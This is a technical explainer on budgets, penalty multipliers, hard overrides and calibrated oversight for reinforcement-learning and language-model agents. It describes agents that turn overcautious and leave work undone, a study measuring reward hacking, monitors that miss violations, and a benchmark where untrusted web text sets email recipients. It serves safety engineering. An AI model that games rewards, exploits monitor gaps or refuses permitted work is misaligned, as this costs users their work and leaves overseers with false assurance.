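The language model agents mentioned above had budgets that varied between runs. The prompt stated a limit on steps, tokens or calls to other software, and the agent saw how much remained after every turn. The researchers trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on office-style coding tasks and a simple grid world. They used six training budgets and gave each its own multiplier, because under one shared constraint an agent could exceed the tight budgets and make up for it by staying under the generous ones.

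Even when told it had a limit of 36 steps, the larger untrained model solved only 37% of tasks within budget, and the smaller one solved 19%. Training with penalties for overspending substantially improved both success and compliance, including at budgets the agents hadn't seen in training. But no method kept every run within budget, and the paper concludes that a strict budget still needs a cutoff.

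A multiplier on overspending alone was one of the weaker methods, with a success rate within budget that averaged 7.46 percentage points below that of the best method for each budget. Adding a penalty for the *size* of the overspend, and halving the multiplier's ceiling to make room for it, reduced the gap to 2.92 points. Giving no reward to any run over budget did nearly as well, with a gap of 3.33 points.

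The training method explains part of this. It compares eight attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all eight overspend, the multiplier lowers every score by the same amount, so the comparison doesn't change, however high the multiplier is. A penalty that grows with the overspend still favours the attempts that came closest to the limit. Most of these results rest on a single training run each, and each agent managed only one kind of resource, so they provide little evidence about several budgets at once.

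### When to add a hard override

A designer needs a hard override when a budget has to hold in every run, because multipliers control only averages or, at best, the frequency of violations over many runs. Multipliers are still useful alongside an override, because an agent that has learned to pace its use of the budget rarely triggers the override.

The override should not hide the consequences of overspending from the agent during training. Language model agents did worse when training stopped every run at its budget than when it let runs continue but gave no reward to those that overspent. The average gaps were 7.56 and 3.33 points. Jeong and colleagues switched off their final check during training so that agents could learn from violations. Haroon and colleagues kept theirs on but subtracted 100 points each time it intervened, so their agents learned to avoid triggering it.

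For the maintenance agent, a program outside the agent can count changed files and refuse the next change when the budget runs out. It can also enforce a divergence budget by computing, before each action, how far the agent's probabilities differ from the reference policy's. If the difference exceeds the remaining budget, the program chooses the action from the reference policy instead. This adds no divergence, so the total can't exceed the budget.

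A risk budget is harder to enforce this way, because the program can only block actions it estimates to be too risky, and an action whose risk it underestimates can still get through.

An override also needs a safe fallback. For example, before the program lets the agent start a database migration, it should reserve enough of the budget to complete or undo the migration. The designer should test the fallback separately. In the three-dimensional quadrotor test, the backup controller was unstable at the interval the researchers had chosen. The trained agent never triggered that controller, so the agent's good flight record didn't reveal the problem.

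## When several budgets still make an agent overcautious

An agent can stay within every budget, never trigger an override and still leave most of its work undone. Budgets stop overlapping penalties from compounding, but an agent can still be overcautious for other reasons. The budgets together may allow too few useful plans, training may settle on a policy that is safe because it does nothing, or the cost estimates may contain safety margins that nobody has added up. Loosening the budgets is the right fix only in the first case.

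### How few plans survive

Suppose the maintenance agent can choose among 1,000 plans for a repair, and each of five budgets admits half of them. If the budgets are independent, so that meeting one makes a plan no more likely to meet another, the number of plans that meet all five is about

$$1{,}000 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 \approx 31$$

Whether 31 plans are enough depends on how many of the original 1,000 would fix the bug. If half would, about 16 of the 31 would too. If only 20 would, any one budget leaves about ten of them, and a designer who tests that budget alone sees no problem. All five budgets together leave fewer than one on average, and the chance that none survives is (31/32)<sup>20</sup>, or about 53%.

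Five budgets that admit the same 500 plans leave the agent all 500, so overlap between budgets doesn't make it more cautious. If the five budgets are independent, each has to admit 87% of the plans for half the plans to satisfy all five. Conflicting budgets restrict the agent most. If one admits only small edits and another only thorough repairs, each might admit half the plans while the two together admit none.

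Doing nothing usually meets every upper limit, so asking whether *any* policy is feasible rarely reveals the problem. The theorem that Jeong and colleagues prove for multipliers, for example, assumes that some policy keeps inside every budget with room to spare, and an idle agent often does. The designer has to add a floor on task value and look for a policy with

$$C_i(\pi) \le d_i \;\text{ for every } i, \qquad J(\pi) \ge J_{\min}$$

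In the earlier repair problem, with task value 20x − x² and a budget of 7, a floor of 80 is feasible because any effort between about 5.5 and 7 meets both conditions. A floor of 95 needs an effort of at least 7.8, so no training method can meet it within the budget. The designer then has to lower the floor or loosen the budget.

### Training that stalls at a useless policy

The closest published test of several budgets against summed penalties is *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Roy, Girgis and colleagues trained video game characters to reach a goal while following rules about how they got there.

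They began with penalties, trying seven weights for each rule, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the task reward. The first rule required the character to look at a marker 90% of the time. All seven weights achieved this, and many also led to good task performance. They then added a rule to stay off lava 99% of the time, which interferes much more with reaching the goal. Only two of the 49 combinations of weights gave a policy that followed both rules and did the task well. With a third rule, to avoid running out of energy 99% of the time, none of the 343 combinations gave a policy that followed all the rules and did the task well.

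Seven values spread over a hundredfold range make a coarse grid, so a good combination of weights may have fallen between the points.

Roy and colleagues then switched to budgets. Each cost was 1 on any step where the character broke a rule and 0 otherwise, so each budget was a share of the time. The character could be off the ground for at most 40% of steps and looking away from the marker for at most 10%. It could be in lava, over a speed limit or short of energy for at most 1% each. Because the budgets were shares of time, the researchers didn't need a separate round of training to find a sensible range of thresholds.

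The agent learned to reach the goal and stay within the limit when it was trained with any one of these budgets. With all five, it stayed within every limit but failed the task entirely, because it had settled on a trivial behaviour that was hard to leave without breaking a constraint.

They then added a sixth constraint, requiring the agent to reach its goal in at least 99% of episodes, and the trained agent met all six. Since the first five limits hadn't changed, the earlier training had failed to find a policy that could meet them and still reach the goal. Loosening the budgets might also have got the agent moving, but it would have given up safety unnecessarily.

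A maintenance agent could stall in the same way. Moving a database to a new server earns no reward until the move is complete, and clumsy early attempts exceed several budgets. The multipliers rise, and the agent learns to leave the database alone. After that, its small random deviations from doing nothing are unlikely to add up to a complete move.

#### Normalized multipliers and the success constraint

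The success constraint also made up for a side effect of another repair. Roy and colleagues kept large multipliers from destabilizing training much as Peng and colleagues did, by making the weights on the task reward and the K constraints add up to 1:

$$\lambda_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{a_0} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}, \qquad \lambda_0 = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k$$

Here λ<sub>0</sub> is the weight on the task reward, a<sub>0</sub> is a constant, and training adjusts each z<sub>k</sub> instead of the multiplier itself. They tested this by giving an agent an impossible rule, never to touch the ground, for 7.5 million steps and then a feasible one for 2.5 million. Training stayed stable with normalization, but without it the multiplier kept growing, the agent's value estimates diverged and its performance collapsed.

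Several violated constraints can take nearly all the weight from the task reward. If a<sub>0</sub> = 0 and one budget has z = 3, the task reward has a weight of 4.7%. With five such budgets, the weight is 1%, so the agent has little reason to make progress on the task until it has satisfied the constraints.

The success constraint has its own multiplier, which rises while the agent is failing. The constraint alone gives only a yes-or-no signal at the end of an episode, so an agent that never reaches the goal never receives a success signal. In the best-performing version, Roy and colleagues therefore also used the success multiplier as the weight on the ordinary task reward whenever it was larger than λ<sub>0</sub>. In the example with five violated budgets, a success constraint with z = 3 raises that weight from 1% to about 17%. When the agent succeeds often enough, the success multiplier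 falls and λ<sub>0</sub> becomes the weight again.

The full method also worked with a second learning algorithm and in a much larger game world with four rules and a success threshold of 80%, although training there took up to 50 million steps. However, its normalized weights never reach zero, so a budget with slack still acts as a small penalty, and several such penalties add up. A large a<sub>0</sub> keeps this effect small.

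A success constraint has as much power as a safety budget, which is dangerous if no policy can meet both. The multipliers then push against each other, and the agent may break a safety limit to complete the task. For the maintenance agent, the floor should cover only repairs that people know can be done within the budgets. On other repairs, handing the work to a person should count as success. A lax threshold is enough for an overcautious agent because, as Roy and colleagues point out, it only gets the agent away from its starting point, after which the other constraints take over.

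#### Later work with many constraints

*Constraints as Rewards* (2025) goes further by defining a robot's whole task as constraints, so the algorithm also tunes the weights among the task's own objectives. This suits goals with a clear finish. An agent has no reason to improve on a target it has already met, so a designer who wants repairs done as fast as possible still needs a reward.

Lim and Yoo say that adding constraints makes the choice of starting multipliers matter more, though they kept the reward intact with eighteen overlapping budgets. Merging the constraints to avoid this problem can backfire. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers agents that must be safe in every state they visit, which in principle requires a multiplier for each state. It warns that combining these limits into one usually produces a policy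 that is too cautious in safe states and still unsafe in hazardous ones. For example, a single multiplier high enough to make an agent careful when deleting tables would make it too cautious when reading logs.

### Margins inside the cost estimates

An agent can have reasonable budgets and well-behaved training and still be timid because it overestimates its costs. Overestimates often come from several people each adding a sensible margin. Suppose the owner of the maintenance agent will accept a 5% risk of an outage, and each unit of effort really adds half a percentage point. The risk model doubles its best estimate to be safe. The designer trains against half the permitted risk, in case the agent slips in use, and the override stops the agent at 80% of that. The risk the agent can actually take is

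$$5\% \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.8 = 1\%$$

In the repair problem, this cuts effort from 10 to 2 and task value from 100 to 36, even though no one set a 1% limit in the design.

#### Why high percentiles multiply

Risk analysts face the same problem. They often estimate a risk by multiplying several uncertain inputs, using a high percentile for each. Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, points out that the result then lies at a higher percentile of the risk's distribution than any of the inputs does of its own.

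The size of the effect is easy to derive if the inputs are independent and lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Let the logarithm of each of n inputs have standard deviation σ. The logarithm of the product is the sum of these logarithms, so its standard deviation is σ√n. An input at its 95th percentile is 1.645σ above its median on the log scale, and n of them together are 1.645nσ above. Measured in standard deviations of the product, this is

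$$\frac{1.645\,n\,\sigma}{\sigma\sqrt{n}} = 1.645\sqrt{n}$$

and the result lies at percentile Φ(1.645√n), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The margins grow with n, but the real uncertainty grows only with √n, because independent errors partly cancel. The last two columns below compare the result with the product's true 95th percentile.

| Inputs, each at its 95th percentile | Percentile of the product | Overestimate, σ = 0.2 | Overestimate, σ = 1 |
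|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | none | none |
| 2 | 99.0% | 1.2 times | 2.6 times |
| 3 | 99.8% | 1.5 times | 8.1 times |
| 5 | 99.99% | 2.5 times | 94 times |

The overestimate grows with σ, although the percentile does not depend on it. Five inputs known fairly well produce a result 2.5 times too high, which an agent might tolerate, but five poorly known inputs produce one 94 times too high.

Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, compared these two measures on simple products and on five simulation studies from the literature. Conservatism compounded greatly in some cases and much less in others. Compounding can be mild because a single input dominates. With σ = 1 for one input and 0.1 for two others, multiplying the three 95th percentiles gives only the 97.5th percentile of the product. Dependence between inputs can also limit compounding.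 If all the inputs are high or low together, their errors don't cancel, and the product of the 95th percentiles is exactly the 95th percentile of the product.

For the maintenance agent, the chance of unrecoverable data loss might be the chance that a deleted table was still in use, times the chance that the backup is bad, times the chance that nobody notices in time. Suppose the median estimates are 10%, 2% and 5%, which multiply to one in 10,000. With σ = 0.5, each 95th percentile is about 2.3 times its median, and multiplying the three 95th percentiles gives about one in 850. The true 95th percentile of the product is about one in 2,400. Under a budget of one in 2,000, an agent that used the first figure would refuse the deletion, even though the deletion meets the budget at the 95th percentile, the level of caution its designers wanted.

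#### Superfund sites and nuclear plants

Burmaster and Harris (1993) argue in *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* that US environmental regulators made this mistake. Superfund is the federal programme for cleaning up contaminated land. The Environmental Protection Agency had decided that after a clean-up, no more than 5% to 10% of the people who might be exposed should face a cancer risk above its goal. According to Burmaster and Harris, its guidance then compounded conservative assumptions, so its clean-up requirements gave far more protection than it had decided on. They object that the limit in force didn't match the stated one, and the same objection applies to hidden margins in an agent with explicit budgets.

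Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide by British nuclear operators, documents the practical consequences. It notes that setting three inputs each ten times worse than the best estimate makes the calculated radiation dose 1,000 times too high. At one site, engineers overestimated the radiation from fuel on a ramp and installed an interlock to keep people out. When they tested it with real fuel, the door still opened because the dose rate was too low to trip the interlock. Another example is an operator that found its worst-case doses were about 200 times higher than its best estimates. On review, even the "best estimates" were conservative enough to serve as the cautious figures.

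The guide also explains how too much caution can make a site less safe. Exaggerating the risk of an accident may lead to extra inspections, which expose maintenance workers to radiation, or may delay the removal of the hazard. An overcautious maintenance agent could similarly leave a security hole open for weeks because the repair looked risky.

#### One margin on the total

The remedy is to use central estimates for the inputs and apply one margin to the total. The designer can draw random values for the inputs thousands of times, multiply each set together, and take the 95th percentile of the products. If the inputs depend on one another, the draws should reflect that.

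The central estimate should be the mean. These quantities are skewed, so the mean rises with uncertainty and reflects how bad the bad cases are, which the median does not. When inputs are independent, the product of their means also equals the mean of their product, so using means adds no hidden margin.

Where a simulation is impractical, Safety Case Forum recommends using values near the 95th percentile for about two inputs and mean values for the rest. By the formula above, five inputs with σ = 0.5 then give a result at about the 96th percentile, compared with the 99.99th when all five are set at their 95th. Jamali (2015), in *Achieving reasonable conservatism in nuclear safety analyses*, warns that analyses often become extremely conservative faster than expert analysts expect, so a rule of thumb is safer than relying on people to notice.

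Designers who remove margins should write down which ones they removed. The nuclear guide describes cases where people cited the same margin as the answer to one unexpected problem after another, until the problems together had used it up. A single visible margin is harder to count twice. That margin also has to cover errors that the inputs share, such as a faulty log behind all three estimates, because independent draws will not reveal them.

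The rule concerns uncertainty within one estimate. An agent can also be overcautious when several mechanisms guard against the same accident and each receives only a small share of one risk total. The designer fixes this by dividing the total differently.

### Pessimism while the agent learns

A single, deliberate layer of pessimism can still make an agent overcautious if the agent needs experience to correct it. In the maze from *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the short path has a cost of 2, or 20 if a guard appears, the long path always has a cost of 4, and the limit is 5. A guard appears 15% of the time, so the short path's average cost is 4.7, and an agent that limits the average takes it. The risk-averse agent limits the average over the worst 5% of runs. On the short path, a guard appears in all of those runs, so only the long path is acceptable.

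That path was feasible and led to the goal, yet the risk-averse agent learned to take it in only 6 of 10 training runs. With a guard present 10% of the time, it did so in 3 of 10. The researchers attribute this to overestimated costs on the long path, which kept the agent from exploring it. An agent that never takes a path gets no evidence that its cost estimate for that path is too high.

Their fix changes only how the agent explores and keeps its final caution the same. While gathering experience, the agent uses optimistic estimates of both reward and worst-case cost, so it tries actions it is uncertain about. The success rates rose to 10 of 10 and 8 of 10. The method doesn't guarantee safety during exploration, so the exploration should happen in a simulator.

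The gains were smaller in a simulation of a building's energy use. The risk-averse agent scored −1,418, while an agent that limited only the average scored −606 but broke the worst-case limit. Optimistic exploration raised the risk-averse agent's score to −1,299, closing about 15% of the gap. Most of the gap may simply be the score lost by preparing for power cuts.

Pessimism did little harm in Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. Their agent starts with a conservative policy that it can fall back on. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then falling back. If the sum would reach the budget, the conservative policy takes over at once. The pessimistic estimate adds an amount proportional to the agent's uncertainty about what will happen next:

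$$\text{cost of a step} + \lambda_{\text{pess}} \times \text{uncertainty about the step}$$

They varied λ<sub>pess</sub> in a task where a cart swings a pole upright while staying within a permitted range. Higher values kept the agent within its limit more reliably and reduced its score, but not significantly. In a navigation task, they started the agent from three fallback policies, some more conservative than others, and it reached optimal performance within the limits from all three. A real remote-controlled car roughly doubled the reward of its starting policy and satisfied its constraint throughout.

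The margin in this method shrinks as the agent collects data, which probably explains why it reduced performance so little. The agent also plans optimistically inside its learned model, which gives it a reason to collect that data. The maze agent was pessimistic but lacked that incentive. Still, Wendl and colleagues varied the strength of pessimism on only one task, and their guarantee requires the fallback policy to be safe.

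Caution in one stage of training may lead to worse behaviour in the next. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-14B on stored preference data from AI feedback, with three strengths of penalty for leaving the reference policy. They then trained each version further against a learned reward model and checked its true accuracy on school mathematics problems. They measured reward hacking by adding up how far the learned reward exceeded true accuracy, and this total rose with the strength of the penalty, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

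This is a reason to test for the effect, but it is very weak evidence that the effect is general. The study covers three settings and one model family. The same penalty strength also scaled the penalty in the second stage, so the experiment can't separate early caution from late caution. The measure is also fragile. It counts only the moments when the learned reward was ahead, and most of the time it wasn't. The gap for the least cautious model reached −3 million, probably because the calculation divides by a starting score that can be close to zero.

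The proposed explanation is also weakly supported. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that a strong penalty makes the model's answers less varied, so that later training exploits the reward model's blind spots faster. But the three models had almost the same entropy, a measure of how varied their outputs are, and the derivation in the paper's appendix implies that entropy should rise with the penalty. A designer can conclude only that a conservative starting policy needs retesting after any further training.

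### Finding the cause

The easiest thing to check first is joint feasibility, or whether repairs can meet all the budgets at once, because the designer can test it on past repairs without any training. The designer collects, say, 200 repairs that engineers completed and judged acceptable, computes every cost measure for each, and counts how many fit all the budgets. If 90% of the repairs fit each of five budgets and the failures are independent, only about 118 fit all five. If almost none fit, the budgets are too tight in combination. If many fit and the agent still does nothing, a good policy exists but the agent hasn't learned it, so the designer should try a success constraint or start training from the engineers' examples.

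The multipliers come next, since training has already produced them. For any feasible policy π<sub>0</sub>, such as doing nothing, the multipliers at the solution of a problem with strong duality satisfy

$$\sum_i \lambda_i\,\big(d_i - C_i(\pi_0)\big) \;\le\; J^* - J(\pi_0)$$

where J\* is the best task value within the budgets. This holds because no policy, π<sub>0</sub> included, can score above J\* once the multipliers are right. In the repair problem, doing nothing leaves slack of 7 and has no value, so the multiplier cannot exceed 91/7 = 13, and its actual value is 6. The designer won't know J\* in advance but can substitute the value the agent reaches with no budgets, which gives a ceiling of about 14. A multiplier that climbs past the ceiling and stays there points to a fault in training. If the designer has added a success constraint, doing nothing is no longer feasible, and multipliers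 that rise without end may mean that the floor is out of reach.

Multipliers that settle at positive values show which budgets bind. Their units differ, so the designer should multiply each by its budget before comparing them. In the repair problem, the product is 6 × 7 = 42, so loosening the budget by 10% should add about 4.2 to task value. The true gain is 3.7 because the value of extra effort falls as the agent does more. If every multiplier is near zero and the agent is still idle, the budgets are probably not the cause. Training may have stalled, or the cause may be an old penalty or an override that triggers too easily.

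The designer can then loosen one budget at a time in a simulator, retrain, and compare the gain with the prediction. If the two are close, the budget is working as designed, and its owner can decide whether the extra value justifies the extra risk. If no single change helps, the designer should loosen all the budgets together, because loosening one of several identical budgets has no effect while the others still apply. Removing one penalty at a time can mislead in a similar way in the removal test for penalties. If loosening all the budgets doesn't help either, the agent is stuck for some other reason.

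Finally, the designer should inspect the margins by comparing predicted and simulated budget use. If the agent predicts a 5% chance of failure for each of 2,000 simulated runs, about 100 should fail. If only 20 do, the estimates contain a fivefold margin, and the designer should trace it through the inputs, the training limit and the override.

Engineers should run this check before using a loosened budget outside the simulator. Raising a 5% budget to 25% would compensate for a fivefold overestimate of the risk, and the agent would behave correctly at first. But if another engineer later corrected the estimate, the agent would be free to take a real 25% risk.

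## One budget for observed violations

Comparing predicted violations with real ones can reveal a hidden margin. If the designer can keep counting real violations while the agent works, those violations can have a single budget. The agent keeps its summed penalty, and a program adjusts the single weight on it until violations occur at a rate the designer chooses, such as 5% of actions. The designer then doesn't need to set a budget for each mechanism.

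William Overman and Mohsen Bayati propose a method of this kind, Calibrated Collective Oversight, in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. Its penalty has the form of attainable utility preservation, but any numerical score can replace the attainable utilities, including a smaller language model's rating. Each decision has four steps:

1. The agent lists some candidate actions and gives each a utility U. The list always includes a baseline action a₀, such as deferring to a person.
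2. Several evaluators score every candidate. A program adds up how far a candidate's scores differ from the baseline's, which gives its deviation Δ.
3. The agent takes the action with the highest U − λΔ, or the baseline if there is a tie.
4. The program observes the loss ℓ, which is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise (or something in between for partial harm), and adjusts λ.

In symbols, with q<sub>i</sub> for the score from evaluator *i*, α for the target and η for the step size,

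$$\Delta(a) = \sum_i \big|q_i(a) - q_i(a_0)\big|, \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\,(\ell - \alpha)$$

Suppose the maintenance agent can defer (utility 0.2), apply a small patch (0.6), or rewrite a module (0.9). The patch has a deviation of 0.2 and the rewrite 1.3. The agent rewrites the module while λ is below about 0.27, applies the patch while λ is between 0.27 and 2, and defers once λ reaches 2. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.1, each violation raises λ by 0.095 and each harmless action lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen harmless actions therefore offset one violation, which matches the target of one violation in twenty actions.

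The update for λ looks like the one for a Lagrange multiplier. A multiplier on divergence would be adjusted according to divergence, but λ multiplies the evaluators' concern and is adjusted according to actual violations, so nobody has to decide how much deviation is acceptable.

The basic rule sets no lower limit on λ, so a long harmless period can push it below zero, and the formula then rewards the agent for departing from the baseline. In one of their experiments, Overman and Bayati keep λ from falling below zero, which is a sensible precaution in any setting.

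### The bound on average loss

The update rule comes from *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023). The paper proves that the rule controls the average loss if the decisions are "eventually safe", meaning that a cautious enough setting brings the average loss down to an acceptable level within a fixed number of steps.

For Calibrated Collective Oversight, let λ̄ be the weight at which the agent always takes the baseline. Such a weight exists if the numbers of states and actions are finite and every other action has a deviation above zero. If the baseline never causes a loss, and λ starts at λ₀, no higher than λ̄ + η, then after T actions

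$$\text{average loss} \;\le\; \alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{T}$$

This follows from summing the updates. The total change in λ equals η times the total loss in excess of αT, so the average loss can stay well above α only if λ keeps climbing. But λ can't climb past λ̄ + η, because once it reaches λ̄ the agent takes the baseline, which causes no loss, and λ falls. The argument requires no assumptions about probability, so it holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. It also holds if λ is kept from falling below zero.

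In the example, λ̄ is 2. If λ starts at zero, the bound is 26% after 100 actions, 7.1% after 1,000 and 5.2% after 10,000. Starting λ at 2 lowers the bound after 100 actions to 6%, but the agent then needs about 350 harmless actions before it first tries a rewrite.

Lekeufack and colleagues had already used the rule to set a penalty weight. In a simulation based on video of a crowded crossing, a robot planned its path by weighing progress towards its goal against distance from pedestrians. With no weight on distance, it arrived in 8.6 seconds but collided with someone. With a large fixed weight, it never arrived. When the rule adjusted the weight, the robot arrived safely in 16 to 17 seconds at three of the four step sizes. At the smallest, the weight changed too slowly and the robot collided. This is only one scene, but it shows that the step size affects safety as well as how fast the average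 settles.

### Why duplicated evaluators don't compound

Suppose someone adds an exact copy of every evaluator. All deviations double, to 0.4 for the patch and 2.6 for the rewrite. Under a fixed weight of 1.2, the summed penalties compound and lower the patch's score from 0.36 to 0.12. Deferring still scores 0.2, so the agent now defers instead of applying the patch.

If the weight λ is adjustable, it settles at half its former value and the agent makes the same choices, because half the weight times twice the deviation gives the same penalty. This is a deduction from the formula, not an experimental result. As with copied budgets, the effective step size doubles, because each unit of λ now multiplies twice the deviation. Halving both η and the starting λ reproduces the original run exactly.

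The closest experiment varied the number of evaluators from one to ten but did not use exact copies. Overman and Bayati report that λ fell as the sum grew, and violation rates stayed within 2.2 percentage points of every target.

However, a single weight can't correct the balance between the penalties in the sum. Suppose deferring is worth 0, a harmless plan is worth 0.9 and a plan that always loses data is worth 1. A style evaluator gives the harmless plan a deviation of 0.3, and a data-loss evaluator gives the dangerous plan 0.9. With a target of 5%, the agent takes the harmless plan about 95% of the time and the dangerous one 5% of the time, for an average value of about 0.9.

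Now suppose the agent has five copies of the style evaluator. The harmless plan's deviation rises to 1.5, so the dangerous plan scores higher at every weight. The agent takes the dangerous plan until λ passes 1.1, then defers until λ falls again. Violations still average 5%, but the agent never takes the harmless plan, and the average value drops to 0.05. An agent can therefore meet its violation target and still be almost useless. As with fixed penalties, the designer has to look for duplicated concerns before relying on the total.

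Because the sum uses absolute values, an action that an evaluator rates as *safer* than the baseline also counts as a deviation. This made sense for attainable utilities, where a gain in ability can be a warning sign, but makes less sense for a reviewer's safety rating. A designer using such ratings could count only scores worse than the baseline's, as long as every harmful action still has a deviation above zero.

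### Results in text games

Overman and Bayati tested the method on two games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventures in which players can get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how useful each available action was. Five evaluators based on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the actions for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The games have no option to do nothing, so the baseline was the action with the fewest ethical violations. The loss counted only violations beyond the baseline's. Each result is an average over ten runs of 100 steps.

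| Target | Violations, *Hero of Kendrickstone* | Reward | Violations, *Pendragon Rising* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the baseline | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

Violations came much closer to the targets than the theorem guarantees. In *Hero of Kendrickstone* with a 5% target, λ peaked at 0.82 on average. If λ̄ were 0.82, the theorem would guarantee only that violations stay within 14.2% after 100 steps.

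The 15% target did not measurably reduce reward in *Hero of Kendrickstone*, where the difference between 55.5 and 54.0 is far smaller than the variation between runs. In *Pendragon Rising*, the same target reduced reward by about a fifth.

Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the violations, and the same labels determined the baseline, so the baseline was safe by construction. The results show that the rule meets a target on those labels, but they don't show whether the labels are right. In a separate software-engineering test with targets from 1% to 25%, the agent submitted flawed patches in 1.3% to 21.0% of cases, and the rate was never more than 4 points from the target.

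### Comparison with a fixed weight

The game experiments included no comparison with a fixed penalty weight, but an appendix to the paper makes one in a grid world. An agent crosses a grid of 120 cells to reach a goal and does harm if it enters a cell where animals live. Animals are common in summer and sparse in winter, and the seasons repeat every 50 steps. Both versions of the agent use the same attainable-utility penalty, with one auxiliary goal for each of eight species.

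Over five runs of 1,000 steps, a fixed weight of 0.2 led to harm on 22.5% of steps and a reward of 62. The adjustable weight, with a target of 22.5%, led to harm on 22.9% of steps and a reward of 70. Its harm rate varied much less between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for the fixed weight.

Shorter runs of 70 steps show where the difference came from. In winter, the agent with the fixed weight once waited 33 steps in a row and visited only 19 cells, while the agent with the adjustable weight never waited more than 12 steps in a row and visited 36. A weight suited to one season causes this overcaution in another. But the agent with the adjustable weight harmed more animals in winter, 55 against 19. It harmed fewer in summer, 61 against 88, so its total over the two runs was slightly higher, 116 against 107. The loss recorded only whether a step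 harmed any animals, so the rule did not limit how many were harmed.

### Missed violations and false alarms

The update can respond only to reported violations. If a monitor misses half of them, λ settles where the reported rate is 5% and the true rate is 10%. False alarms make the agent too cautious. If the monitor catches every violation but also flags 4% of harmless actions, the budget leaves room for real violations in only about 1% of actions. If it flags more than 5% of harmless actions, including deferrals, λ rises without limit and the agent always defers.

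Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, analyse reporting errors for the same kind of update, applied to an image classifier that lists several possible answers. They find that equal numbers of missed and false reports cancel, while an imbalance biases the result. When they flipped reports at random, the lists became longer than necessary. Random flips tend to lengthen the lists because harmless outcomes are more common than violations, so flipping creates more false reports than missed ones.

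Late reports are less of a problem. Overman and Bayati show that a delay of up to D actions adds D/T to the bound, so a delay of 50 actions adds half a percentage point after 10,000 actions. But some outcomes need slow human checking, and people can't check them all. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) studies how to choose which cases to follow up and for how long.

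The guarantee also requires a safe baseline. If deferring halfway through a database migration causes an outage, raising λ only makes such outages more common. The guarantee fails too if every evaluator gives a harmful action the same score as the baseline, because the action's deviation is then zero and no weight will stop the agent from taking it.

### Protection from the first action

A long-run average doesn't protect against a single catastrophe, because λ rises only after the harm. In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) write that "averages cannot retire an incident that has already occurred." They consider a hospital that limits errors to 5% of the answers its AI system releases. Their method withholds answers until the evidence shows that some confidence threshold is safe enough. Its guarantee covers every point in time at once, with high probability, but allows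 a larger excess over 5% when the system has released few answers.

In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) calibrate before deployment instead. They observe that users want to set a risk level, but algorithms require a penalty weight or a divergence budget. Their method starts from a safe reference policy and caps how many times more likely the new agent can be to take any action than the safe policy. It reweights data from the safe policy to estimate the risk at each cap, then raises the cap until the estimate, with a margin for limited data, reaches the user's limit.

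This lets a designer choose a divergence limit from a risk tolerance. A cap on how much more likely an action can become also handles rare actions better than a budget in nats, which an agent can use up on one rare event. If no action can become more than twice as likely, a one-in-a-million action can't exceed two in a million per decision. The risk guarantee holds on average over the calibration datasets the designer might have collected, so it can fail for a particular dataset. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) aims to address this problem.

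### When separate budgets are still needed

A low overall violation rate can hide a concentration of serious violations. If 2% of the maintenance agent's actions are deletions, a 1% limit on all violations would allow half of the deletions to be wrong. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in agents that call software tools. A tool call has several fields, and text from an untrusted web page may reasonably influence the body of an email but should never determine its recipient. In one benchmark, a system with a 10% limit on all violations had an overall violation rate of 2.9% but let through every attack on fields such as the recipient.

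Giving serious violations more weight in the total did not fix this. Rahman and colleagues tried several weightings with a 1% limit on violations in those fields. With each weighting, at least one of six language models exceeded the limit, in one case reaching 21.2%. A separate threshold for each type of field kept violations at 0.3% or less but considerably reduced useful actions.

Each limit needs its own calibration data. With n calibration examples of one type, the smallest limit the method can certify is 1/(n + 1), so a 1% limit needs 99 examples and a 0.01% limit needs 9,999. Login credentials appeared at most 22 times in a calibration set, which is too few for a 1% limit. Unrecoverable data loss needs a probability budget based on a risk model, together with a hard override, because the designer can't set a limit on it by waiting for examples.

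Statistical corrections for several limits can bring back compounding. *MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2025) notes that a general method for certifying many limits at once can become too conservative because it corrects for the number of tests. The paper avoids this by setting the thresholds of several filters in order of priority. Its budgets limit the cost of each filter's interventions, such as refusing to answer, so a designer can use them to limit caution directly.

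When violations are frequent enough to count, the designer can give each kind its own target, group of evaluators and weight. The earlier proof still applies if the weights cannot be negative and every action that causes a given kind of violation has a positive deviation in that kind's group. In the example with five style evaluators, the style weight would fall to zero if style violations stayed below their target. The agent could then take the harmless plan again, while the data-loss weight would still limit the dangerous one.
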